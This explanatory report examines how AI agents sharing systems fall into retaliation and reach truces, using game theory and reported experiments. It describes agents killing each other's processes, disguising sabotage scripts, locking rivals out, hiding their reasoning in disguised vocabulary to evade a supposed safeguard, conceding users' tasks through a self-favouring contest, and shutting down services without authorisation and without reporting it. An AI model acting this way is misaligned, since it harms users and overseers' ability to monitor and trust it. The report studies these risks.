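# Tacit truces between AI agents that retaliate against one another

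## What is a tacit truce between AI agents?

A tacit truce between AI agents exists when agents that had been damaging one another's work have all stopped, though no authority or contract requires them to. The idea comes from the study of wars, price competition and quarrels between neighbours, where hostilities sometimes pause without a formal agreement. It now also applies to software, because organisations run many AI agents on the same machines, where they can interfere with one another.

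Suppose two agents share a job queue, the list from which a server takes its next piece of work. Agent A runs software tests for one team, agent B processes data for another, and both have administrator rights, so each can cancel any job in the queue. A finds the queue full and cancels a long job of B's to make room. B sees in the log that A cancelled its job, and cancels A's tests in return. A cancels again, and by evening neither team has any results. Both agents would get more done if each stopped cancelling the other's jobs. Either could write this in the log, but neither can make the other keep a promise to stop.

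The case is invented, but its elements are real. In April 2026 Anthropic reported, in the safety document for its model Claude Mythos Preview, that a researcher had asked an early version to end one evaluation on a server. The model recklessly took down every other user's similar evaluations too, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes deliberate attacks in an experiment where agents with incompatible instructions for one codebase wrote scripts to repeatedly kill each other's processes.

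### Agents, strikes and truces

An AI agent here means a language model that acts through tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop that sets an agent apart from a single prompt. The model plans, the software around it turns the plan into an action such as a command on a server, the model observes the outcome, and the loop starts again. Retaliation depends on this loop, since an agent that observes a cancelled job can change what it does next. Two running copies of one model, each with its own context, count as two agents.

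A shared environment is any medium where one agent's actions change what another can do, such as a server, a code repository or a market. Agents often meet in one without anyone planning it. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that deliberately connected their agents, but agents working for different people in the same organisation could still encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Nobody has given such agents rules for dealing with one another.

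Here, an agent strikes when it harms another agent's work and holds when it leaves that work alone. Retaliation is a strike in response to another strike, or to something that looked like one. The definition includes apparent strikes because much of the damage in a shared environment has no target. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a guide for Harvard researchers, gives the example of agents in several jobs that share a home directory, where an automatic update in one job can delete the version of the software that another is running. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managing job queues flooded the system with requests, as often as 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. The agents could have done this without aiming at one another, but an agent whose jobs kept failing could still have taken it for a strike.

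In a retaliation loop, each side answers the other's last strike with one of its own. A truce is a state in which all sides have stopped striking and each expects the others to keep holding back. An agent "expects" this if it acts as though it does, whatever goes on inside the model. A fight can also end without a truce, either because one side gives up or because of a lockout, a strike that removes the other agent's ability to act, for example by revoking its access to the server. Anthropic's researchers used a slightly different test and counted a truce when all the agents agreed to a resolution. That test excludes fights that stopped without an agreement and includes agreements that might not have lasted.

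### Who or what holds the truce up

Some truces have an enforcer. Purdue University's research-computing centre, RCAC, gives AI agents written rules for one of its clusters. Heavy work must go through a job scheduler instead of the shared login machines, and administrators may kill work that degrades the system for everyone. If A and B worked under an administrator like that, the administrator could take away their power to cancel each other's jobs, and neither would have to trust the other. Software can also be the enforcer. Reid and colleagues list smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of a deal automatically, among the devices that let agents make enforceable promises. An enforcer that works explains most of why a truce holds, so this report is about truces without one.

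A truce may rest on promises that nobody can enforce or check. For example, A and B might each write in the log that they will cancel no more jobs. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because they take no effort to send and bind no one. Cheap talk can be honest, but Reid and colleagues use the term for the dishonest kind, in which an agent misstates its position to secure an agreement, say by claiming to have finished a job that it never finished. They also describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over time and defects when the stakes are highest. Until then, its record of kept promises looks the same as an honest agent's.

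A truce can also form without any promise. A stops cancelling B's jobs, B notices that its jobs are finishing and stops too, and neither sends a message. Agents did something close to this when Anthropic's researchers had several of them sell for their own profit in a pricing game with no direct communication. The agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Reid and colleagues would class this as tacit collusion, in which agents converge on a strategy solely by observing each other's actions. The result is fair evidence that agents can settle into mutual restraint without talking, but weaker evidence about truces, since every seller could read every price and none had sabotaged another beforehand.

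The pricing game also shows that restraint between agents is not good in itself, because it made customers pay higher prices. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* treats this as an unsolved trade-off for developers, who want to train agents that avoid turf wars but do not secretly collude. The disposition that lets A and B harmlessly leave each other's jobs alone may be hard to separate from the one that lets sellers keep prices up.

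Strictly speaking, only the wordless truce is tacit. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book about people and states, the economist Schelling (1980) used the term more broadly. His tacit bargaining covers parties who cannot or will not negotiate, and also parties who could negotiate but would not trust each other to keep an agreement. The exchange of promises in the log is also tacit in this broader sense, because if the truce between A and B lasts, something other than their words is sustaining it.

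### Why strike, and why stop

A simple game illustrates what that something might be. In each round, A and B choose at the same moment whether to strike or hold. If both hold, both get a decent day's work done. If only one strikes, it gets the whole queue and the other gets nothing. If both strike, each completes a few jobs. The numbers below are the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B holds | B strikes |
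|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A strikes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, if B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 5 by striking. If B strikes, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by striking. So A does better by striking whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore strike and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first tried out on two colleagues in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls 5 the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. Any four numbers in that order produce the same dilemma.

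Mutual striking is also the only equilibrium in a single round, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. A promise to hold does not change this, because it does not alter any of the four payoffs. Schelling thought players in this position could reach the better outcome only if they trusted each other or could make enforceable promises.

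Repetition offers another way, because A and B will meet in the queue again tomorrow, and what B does then can depend on what A does today. Suppose both follow a severe rule of holding until the other strikes, then striking in every round after that. If A strikes now, it gets 5 instead of 3 in this round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Whether A does better by striking depends on how much those later rounds matter.

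The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to the present one, including the chance that there is a next round at all. Suppose that after every round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, and that A discounts the future for no other reason, so δ is 0.9. The agents can then expect ten rounds on average, including this one. Holding throughout is worth 30 to A. Striking at once is worth 5 now and 1 in each of the nine expected later rounds, or 14 in all. A does far better to hold, and so does B, even without an enforcer. If the chance of another round is only 10 per cent, δ is 0.1 and each agent does better to strike, which is worth about 5.1, compared with about 3.3 for holding.

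The agents must also be uncertain about when their interaction will end. If both know which round is the last, both will strike in it because no punishment can follow. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Schelling pointed out that parties with only one large matter between them can create something like repetition by dividing it into small consecutive parts, so that neither risks more than one part at a time. A job queue is already divided into consecutive jobs.

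Repetition makes peace possible but not certain. If B is going to strike in every round, A's best reply is to do the same, since holding alone earns 0 and striking earns 1. Endless fighting is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, just as mutual holding can be. The two can also take turns striking, each in answer to the other's last strike. Each then earns 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5 a round, which is more than the 1 from constant fighting but less than the 3 from mutual holding. The payoffs do not determine which of these patterns A and B will fall into. That depends on what each expects of the other, which is why the definition of a truce mentions expectations.

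This reasoning assumes players who want the highest total and can work out how to get it. A language model receives no points for a finished job, and its training and instructions may push it towards holding or striking for reasons that the payoff table leaves out. Researchers have begun to test language models as players. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has agents play a repeated game of attack or restraint, logs their public messages and private reasoning, and cautions that prompts and training data shape what such players do. The base game provides a standard to compare that behaviour with, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

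### What "stable" can mean

A truce is self-enforcing if no side gains by breaking it, given how the others would respond. When A and B both follow the severe rule, their truce is self-enforcing at a δ of 0.9 but not at 0.1. The payoffs determine the threshold between these two values.

The threat of permanent retaliation deters deliberate breaches, but it also prevents the truce from recovering after an accident. Suppose an automatic update kills one of A's jobs and A blames B. Under the severe rule, A then strikes forever and B does the same, ending a truce that neither side wanted to break. Under a milder rule, each agent copies the other's last move, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one error between two such players sets off a long chain in which they take turns striking.

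B also cannot tell whether A is sincere and will keep the truce as long as B does, or is an opportunist that will strike when it would benefit. This doubt can end a truce even between two sincere agents because, as Schelling observed, a party may abandon cooperation merely to protect itself against the other's incentive to cheat. The problem is worse if one agent can lock the other out, because an agent without access cannot retaliate in later rounds. A worried agent therefore has a motive to lock the other out first. AI agents also have less information than people do for judging each other's intentions. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability do not deter them, and Anthropic's researchers add that agents have "no court to appeal to".

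All of these tests are complicated by the fact that the threat of punishment deters breaches, but a truce is an agreement to stop punishing. Suppose that during the fight B wrote a script that cancels A's jobs whenever one of B's own disappears. If B leaves the script running after the truce, the threat remains real, but the next faulty update that removes one of B's jobs will set it off, and A may find the script and think B is preparing to attack. If B deletes the script to show good faith, A has one less reason to keep the truce.

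Holding the threat of retaliation in reserve does not guarantee that the truce will last either. If A breaks the truce, B can punish A as threatened only by going back to rounds worth 1, when a fresh truce would bring 3, so B does better to forgive. A can work this out beforehand. If B forgives at once, A gets 5 in the round when it breaks the truce and 3 in every round after that, for a total of 2 more than it would have earned by keeping the truce.

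## What happened when AI agents fought over a shared system?

In the turf-war experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, the agents could not all do well by leaving each other alone, as the two agents in the job queue could. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A fourth machine ran a backend, the server side of an application, written in Python. The researchers told one copy to migrate this backend to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript, and told none of them about the others. The agents worked for four hours in each episode, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model, from the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

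The payoffs here are harsher than in the base game, where A and B each earn 3 when both hold. If all three agents hold, nobody migrates anything, and if one finishes, the other two fail. The agents therefore cannot all simply go back to work after a truce. They have to settle what happens to the backend or let someone else decide. They also cannot divide the work, because there is only one backend. By contrast, in another part of the study, swarms of 10 to 80 agents built a text-based game together, and the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most clashes by keeping to their own files.

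### How the sabotage escalated

All the models that Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose. The interference was real, but it began with agents following their own instructions. When the Rust agent installs its version of the backend, the Go agent's version stops running. The Go agent doesn't know there is a Rust agent, and it finds its work undone. If it puts its own version back, the Rust agent finds its work undone too, so each can believe that it is only defending itself.

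The agents then began attacking one another deliberately. They killed one another's processes (running programs) and wrote scripts to keep killing them automatically. They disabled one another's user accounts and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to pass its Rust program off as the TypeScript one so that its rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised a process-killing script as a routine health monitor. Anthropic describes the tools as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

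Automation and disguised code both make such a fight harder to stop. An agent that decides to stop fighting also has to find and remove its own scripts. Disguises can misdirect retaliation when more than two agents are involved. Each of two agents knows who attacked it, but with three, a victim may retaliate against an innocent Go agent because another agent's code looked like the Go agent's work.

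Some agents considered ending the fight by locking the others out. A Mythos Preview agent noted that it had root access (full control of the machine) and could remove the other two agents' administrator rights. It called this very aggressive and potentially harmful to "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless war that would leave the system unusable for everyone. The agent could see a lockout as a way to restore order without thinking of the others as enemies. Its rivals also had administrator rights and could have reasoned the same way, and then whichever agent acted first would have won.

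### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent settled it by locking the others out. It ended by passivity if all but one of the agents refused to take further part. It ended in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way. The remaining runs never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved at the four-hour limit. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

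Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 finished as truces only after one agent had ended the conflict by force and then reversed the lockout, so the figure for Mythos 5 doesn't mean that its agents kept the peace from the start. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving a conflict productively, and concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better coordinated one and may resort to force sooner. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months before the experiment, similarly reports that in safety tests Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8.

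Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the reversed lockouts, since rivals without access cannot retaliate. An agent that cared only about finishing its migration would leave them locked out. One that lets them back in must have another motive, perhaps the kind of concern for colleagues that the Mythos Preview agent expressed, or a judgement about what the people in charge would want. A truce based on such a motive can hold even when the agents won't interact for long. It may also be fragile, because a different prompt or a newly trained model could remove the motive without changing anything in the payoff table.

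### How the agents reached a truce

The agents that broke out of the loop did so after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. This gave them less reason to retaliate against each strike, since an agent that strikes because it is following instructions won't necessarily keep attacking regardless of what the others do. They could also discuss how three people had asked for incompatible things.

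The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the agents had no preset means of communication, so they used what they could all read, including text files and commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved change in a codebase. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised there for their malicious behaviour. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background). The agents also removed their malicious code, explained how the conflict had arisen and asked for a human to intervene.

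Other agents can rely on some of these steps more than others. An apology in a commit message does not, by itself, bind the agent that wrote it. Deleting a script stops it from killing more processes, and agents with administrator rights can check whether it is gone. They may not find everything, though, because the agents had worked hard to hide some of these programs from one another.

Many of these truces depended on the call for a human. The agents had no enforcer during the fight, but they stopped because they expected, or at least hoped, that someone with authority would decide which language to use. A truce that only has to last until that decision is easier to make than one that has to last on its own, because each agent can stop fighting without accepting that its migration has failed.

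Anthropic suspects that success depended partly on whether a model considers how the other agents see the situation and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating in the name of their instructions, which produced the worst behaviour in the experiment. The other suspected factor is whether a model has both enough independence to work unsupervised and enough judgement to stop and ask when its orders are ambiguous. Anthropic treats how to achieve this as an open question. Both ideas fit the results, but the experiment did not test either separately. The newer models differ from the older ones in training as well as ability, and any of these differences could have produced more truces.

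### The bake-off and the users who lost

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute without waiting for a human. They held a bake-off, a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language and gave the winner control of the codebase. In the run that Anthropic describes in most detail, the Rust agent expected to win such a contest and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

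Anthropic calls this a "self-negotiated commitment device". A commitment device is an arrangement by which people bind themselves in advance, such as handing a stake to a third party who will keep it if they back out. The agents had no third party and no stake, so the losers were bound only by their earlier agreement to the contest. They kept their word, even though the payoff table gave them reason to go back to sabotage as soon as they lost, because holding would now earn them nothing. This is fairly strong evidence that agents can honour a promise that nobody enforces, even when it means failing the whole task, although it comes from a handful of runs that lasted a few hours each.

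*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that although the truce succeeded, the agents failed the people who had delegated work to them. Two of the three users lost what they had asked for, through an agreement they had no part in. The agents were acting for those users, so the choice of programming language was not theirs to concede. The contest may also not have measured what the users wanted. A team might ask for TypeScript because its programmers already know it, which a speed test would not measure.

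However, no outcome could have given all three users what they wanted, because the researchers had chosen conflicting instructions. The objection therefore depends on how this outcome compares with the other ways the fight could have ended.

| How the fight ends | Whose migration survives | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The winner's | Whichever agent locks the others out |
| Passivity | That of the agent still working | Whichever agent refuses to give up |
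| Truce by standing down | Nobody's for now | A person, if one responds |
| Truce by bake-off | The winner's | A test that the agents chose |
| Not settled | Nobody's reliably | Nobody |

The bake-off is clearly better than continued sabotage, which leaves all three users without a dependable backend and fills their server with malware. It is also better than a lockout. Two users lose either way, but after a bake-off the surviving version has at least passed a test, and the losing agents still have their accounts. It compares less well with standing down. When the agents stop and call for a human, the people who gave the instructions can still decide between them, and they lose only time, though that could be serious if the agents stop on a Friday night and nobody reads the message until Monday. If the choice is easy to undo, the agents might reasonably hold the contest, keep the old version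 and tell all three users what they did. The objection to a bake-off is strongest when the agents don't tell them, because a user who hears only that the dispute is over has no chance to reopen it.

Developers could try to solve this by training agents never to give up an assigned task, but that disposition kept the older models fighting. Anderson writes that agents that readily drop their own task for one a group gives them are more likely to join in large-scale collusion. He cites a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI agents, in which one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. He adds that agents trained to resist pressure from other agents may become so attached to their current goal that they are harder for people to correct. The losers of the bake-off deferred to their peers' agreement on a programming language, and the same readiness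 to defer would be dangerous if the peers had agreed on something harmful.

The commentary proposes taking the decision away from the agents through rules they cannot rewrite. These would limit each agent's access rights, set when work must stop and go back to a human, and have someone other than the agents judge whether the job is done. Giving one agent a title is not enough. In some of the game-building swarms, Anthropic's researchers named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the results. The commentary says this was because the chief executive could not cancel anyone's work or control a budget. An orchestrator with real control could have prevented the turf war by choosing one language before any agent started.

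### A fight that nobody planned

Anthropic says that behaviour it had observed in real-world deployment inspired the experiment. It doesn't identify the case, but it had already described a similar fight in June 2026. Its automated monitoring of internal use had detected what the system card calls a "multiagent turf war" between Mythos 5 agents assigned to solve maths problems. A fault in the software that launched them sometimes placed several agents in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a request limit. Many of the agents killed others in their directory and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They gave processes false names, launched decoys and wrote background scripts to kill duplicates.

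Some agents also mistook the other agents' attacks for an automated safeguard that killed their processes when it found certain keywords in their written reasoning. They therefore decided to reason in a "disguised vocabulary", which could not protect them from the other agents and risked making their reasoning harder for people to follow.

In some ways this accident is more worrying than the experiment. The agents' instructions didn't conflict, and each agent could have solved its problems without stopping the others from solving theirs, as in the base game. They fought over a shortage that somebody's mistake had created. This case fits Anderson's warning that overeager agents could turn increasingly subtle mistakes into conflict even in settings meant for cooperation. It also shows how a misreading can prevent a truce, since an agent that blames a keyword filter has nobody to apologise to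 or make an offer to. The agents in the experiment could start negotiating only after they worked out that they were dealing with other agents.

Anthropic observed only one such incident, although it monitors most of its internal traffic. It describes these fights as rarer than other kinds of misconduct that each appeared in less than 0.01 per cent of completions (individual model outputs). This suggests that few of the company's agents were fighting at the time, but it is much weaker evidence of the risk when agents share a directory, because the count includes outputs from agents that had no other agent to fight. The share of accidental encounters that led to a fight would be a more useful figure.

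*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from September 2026, comes closer to measuring that. It gave agents tasks that needed something another program was already using, such as disk space, a network port or memory on a graphics processor. The agent could stop the other program but had no authorisation to do so. The researchers ran 268 such cases with 17 models from six families, including GPT, Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent completed its task and the other program failed. One agent running GPT-5.5 shut down a live service to free a graphics processor for a training job. Another, running Qwen3.8-Max, cancelled a team's recurring meeting because it needed the room.

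When the researchers told agents to avoid affecting existing tasks, the takeovers became less common but did not stop. In 31.9 per cent of the successful takeovers, the agent's final message to the user mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. The programs that lost out in this benchmark were ordinary software and could not retaliate. An agent in their place would have found its work destroyed without explanation, much as the agents did at the start of the turf war.

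### What the 98 per cent leaves open

The turf-war experiment shows what can happen after a conflict has started, but not how often conflicts start. The researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents root access, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use, according to the commentary. Without root access, the agents would have had fewer ways to harm one another, and they might have talked sooner or failed at their tasks. The truce rate for Mythos 5 is therefore not a forecast for a company's servers.

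The agents in each run were also copies of a single Claude model, and copies tend to think alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time in an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. This similarity might make a truce easier, because if one agent finds a bake-off fair, the others probably will too. It doesn't always help, since copies of one model colluded in the study's pricing game but all defected at the same moment in its repeated prisoner's dilemma. The results from Xie and colleagues suggest that models from other developers would also strike first, but their benchmark did not test truces, so it doesn't show whether a Claude agent and a GPT agent could then agree to one.

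Mythos 5 may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic found that the model was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that possibility. In other tests, researchers altered the model's internal activity to reduce this awareness, and its behaviour did not change dramatically. They did not make that check in the turf war.

The experiment provides the least evidence about whether the truces lasted. Anthropic counted the truces but did not report how often the agents resumed fighting. Each run lasted four hours, so a truce reached after two hours could be observed for at most two more. The agents did not have to keep the agreement through a week of new tasks, or after a restart that erased their memory of it. If they had missed one disguised script during the clean-up, and it killed a process the next day, the run would still have counted as a truce.

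## When does keeping a truce pay each side?

Whether a truce outlasts a four-hour experiment depends partly on what each side could gain by breaking it. From the 1970s onwards, economists worked out the conditions for a lasting truce between players, such as rival firms, who care about their total winnings over time. The thresholds below show when self-interest alone would keep two agents at peace. Suppose for now that A and B see every strike and know all the payoffs.

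### How patient each side must be

A and B have stopped cancelling each other's jobs, and each will respond to any new strike by fighting forever, a rule game theorists call the grim strategy. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before it, so earning 1 in every round forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

If A keeps holding, it earns 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If A strikes, it earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

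3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what A gains from one breach. The denominator is the difference between A's payoff from striking an agent that keeps the truce and its payoff from striking one that strikes back. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, a δ of 0.5 means two rounds on average, including the present one, so even agents on short tasks could meet that condition.

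The threshold can differ between the two sides. Suppose B's jobs are so large that sharing the queue is worth only 2 a round to B. B's threshold is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so if δ is 0.7, A would keep the truce and B would break it. If sharing is worth no more to B than fighting, B will break the truce however patient it is. The losers of the bake-off in Anthropic's experiment were in that position, but they kept their word anyway.

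The threshold also depends on how quickly the victim reacts, because a round lasts until the victim can notice a strike and respond to it. Suppose a task has a 20 per cent chance of ending in any given hour. If B checks its jobs every hour, δ is 0.8. If B checks every four hours, A can use the whole queue for four hours before B responds, and δ, the chance that the task is still running by then, is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The truce is self-enforcing if B checks every hour but not if it checks every four hours.

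Permanent fighting is a drastic response to one cancelled job. Suppose instead that both agents strike for k rounds after a breach and then restore the truce. The breach still gains A 2 now, and it costs A 2 in each of the next k rounds. A therefore keeps the truce if

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

One round of punishment never deters an agent with a δ below 1. At a δ of 0.9, for example, A gains 2 by breaking the truce and loses only 1.8 from the punishment. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.618, and three are enough if it is at least 0.544. The threshold approaches 0.5 as the punishment gets longer.

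In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play with these payoffs and told them the chance that the game would end after each round. The chances were 10, 25 and 75 per cent, or δ values of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so a truce could be self-enforcing in the first two cases but not the third. The models, now several generations old, played differently as the chance changed and often mentioned it in their reasoning, but they didn't always draw the right conclusion. One Gemini model wrote that because of the 25 per cent chance of ending, it should "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". Its opponent was a simple program that usually copied the model's last move and sometimes forgave a strike, and the model would have done better to cooperate with it.

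### What the folk theorem adds

The threat of renewed fighting can support many arrangements besides a truce. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied players who respond to any breach by returning permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. If the players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than that equilibrium does.

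The folk theorem extends this result to harsher punishments. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for two players, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs, provided that each gets more than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. After a breach, both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed behaviour. If either stops punishing early, the punishment starts again.

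In the base game that lowest level is 1, because an agent that always strikes earns at least 1. Mutual striking is also the one-shot equilibrium, so Friedman's simple threat can sustain every outcome that the folk theorem allows here.

Both agents can have reason to keep an unfair arrangement. Suppose B always holds while A strikes in every second round. A then averages 4 a round and B averages 1.5. B would prefer a proper truce, but 1.5 is still better than the 1 it would get from fighting. If any departure from the pattern leads to permanent fighting, neither agent gains by departing once δ is above about 0.84. B's user could therefore get poor service indefinitely, even though B was acting sensibly given what it expected of A.

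Taking turns requires less patience than a truce. Suppose A has the whole queue in odd rounds and B has it in even ones. An agent whose turn it is to hold earns 0 now, 5 in the next round, and keeps alternating, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). If it strikes out of turn and starts a permanent fight, it gets 1/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when δ is 0.25 or higher. Two agents with a one-in-three chance of another round could therefore share a queue by taking turns, even though they could not keep a truce.

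Endless fighting remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) describes the set of possible equilibrium outcomes as essentially unrestricted when players care enough about the future. A high δ therefore makes a truce possible without making it likely. Two agents that different teams have just started on the same server have no shared history from which to judge whether to expect fighting or a truce.

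### Why the threat may be hollow

After a breach, both agents would do better with a new truce than with permanent fighting, which weakens the threat to fight forever. That threat can still be part of an equilibrium in the standard theory, which only requires that no player gains by changing course alone. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that under the grim strategy even the player who broke the agreement keeps striking. Neither player gains by stopping while the other continues.

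However, two players who can talk can agree to stop retaliating. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find the usual argument inconsistent for this reason. If the players believe they can cooperate, one breach is no reason to give up cooperation for good. A can propose that they overlook its strike, and B has good reason to agree.

Farrell and Maskin therefore propose a stricter test. An arrangement is weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position where both would rather switch to another part of the same arrangement. The economists Bernheim and Ray independently arrived at the same definition. A truce backed by the grim strategy fails the test, since both sides would rather return to peace than carry out the fighting. Endless fighting passes, because it has no better part to switch to. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can also pass,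 though Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledge in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that early versions of notes one of them circulated in 1983 and 1984 wrongly denied this.

Other economists question whether players can forgive a breach so easily. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Asheim in which the original agreement survives as a social norm, and either player can insist on returning to it at any time. This can make forgiveness dangerous, because if A and B agree to skip a punishment, either can strike during the supposed peace and then demand a return to the norm. That strike goes unpunished under the norm because both players had already departed from it.

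AI agents might have such a norm if a developer had written the response to a breach into their instructions. B could also leave the punishment to a script that runs regardless of what A says. Without either measure, the renegotiation problem is worst for agents that communicate easily. The commit messages that helped agents end the turf war would also let them agree to overlook a breach, which would be harder for agents that could not exchange messages.

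### How penance makes the threat credible

Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, solved the problem by making punishment profitable for the victim. The player who broke the truce holds back while the victim strikes, and then the truce resumes. If agent A cancels agent B's job on Monday, A leaves the whole queue to B on Tuesday, and they share it again on Wednesday.

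For one round of penance to deter a breach, A must prefer keeping the truce to striking and then paying for it. Only two rounds differ. Holding brings A 3 now and 3 in the next round, while striking brings 5 now and 0 in the next. A therefore holds if

3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

A must also be willing to do the penance. If it holds, it earns 0 now and 3 in the next round. If it strikes instead, both agents strike and A earns 1 now, but the penance starts again and A earns 0 in the next round. A therefore accepts the penance if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3, which is true whenever δ is at least 2/3. B prefers to carry out the punishment, because it earns 5 by striking an agent that holds and only 3 from an immediate return to the truce, so it will refuse if A asks to skip the penance.

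Two rounds of penance deter A at a lower δ, but A will accept two rounds at 0 only if 3δ² ≥ 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.577. The table compares penance with punishment by mutual fighting. The third column converts the lowest δ into an average number of rounds, counting the present one.

| Response to a breach | Lowest δ | Average rounds | Victim's payoff per round of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
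| Fight permanently | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Fight for one round | None below 1 | None | 1 |
| Fight for two rounds | 0.618 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Fight for three rounds | 0.544 | 2.2 | 1 |
| One round of penance | 0.667 | 3 | 5 |
| Two rounds of penance | 0.577 | 2.4 | 5 |

The 2/3 threshold applies only to a single round of penance. According to Farrell and Maskin, van Damme showed that renegotiation-proof cooperation is possible at the same values of δ as ordinary cooperation, which are 0.5 and above in the base game. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found an incorrect step in one of Farrell and Maskin's general proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The one-round penance doesn't depend on that proof, since the arithmetic above is enough to check it.

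Penance works here because the victim gains from striking. Farrell and Maskin show that renegotiation is a bigger obstacle in some other games. In one model of two firms that can undercut each other's prices, the firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it.

Strikes between AI agents also vary in how much they benefit the striker. B gets a free place in the queue if it cancels A's job, but it may gain nothing by deleting A's files. In that case, B has no more reason to punish A than it had under the grim strategy. Penance also requires A to leave itself undefended while B strikes. A might accept that if the worst B could do was take the queue for a day, but not if B could use the day to delete A's account.

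### When one strike can end the fight

So far the victim of a strike has always been able to retaliate. An agent with wide permissions may be able to prevent this by locking the other out, as happened in the turf war. Suppose a surprise strike has a probability q of locking the other agent out for good. The striker earns 5 in the first round either way. If the lockout succeeds, the striker has the queue to itself and earns 5 in every later round. If it fails, the two agents fight permanently and each earns 1 a round from then on.

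At a δ of 0.9, earning 1 in every later round is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9. Striking is therefore worth

5 + 9 × [5q + (1 − q)] = 14 + 36q.

Holding is worth 30, so the truce fails once q exceeds 16/36, or about 0.44.

For other values of δ, the highest q at which the truce can hold is 1 − 1/(2δ). This limit is 0.25 when δ is 2/3, and it stays below 0.5 however patient the agents are. If an agent has a better than even chance of locking the other out, striking is always in its self-interest. An agent with root access on a shared machine might well have such a chance, since it can remove the other's access with a single command.

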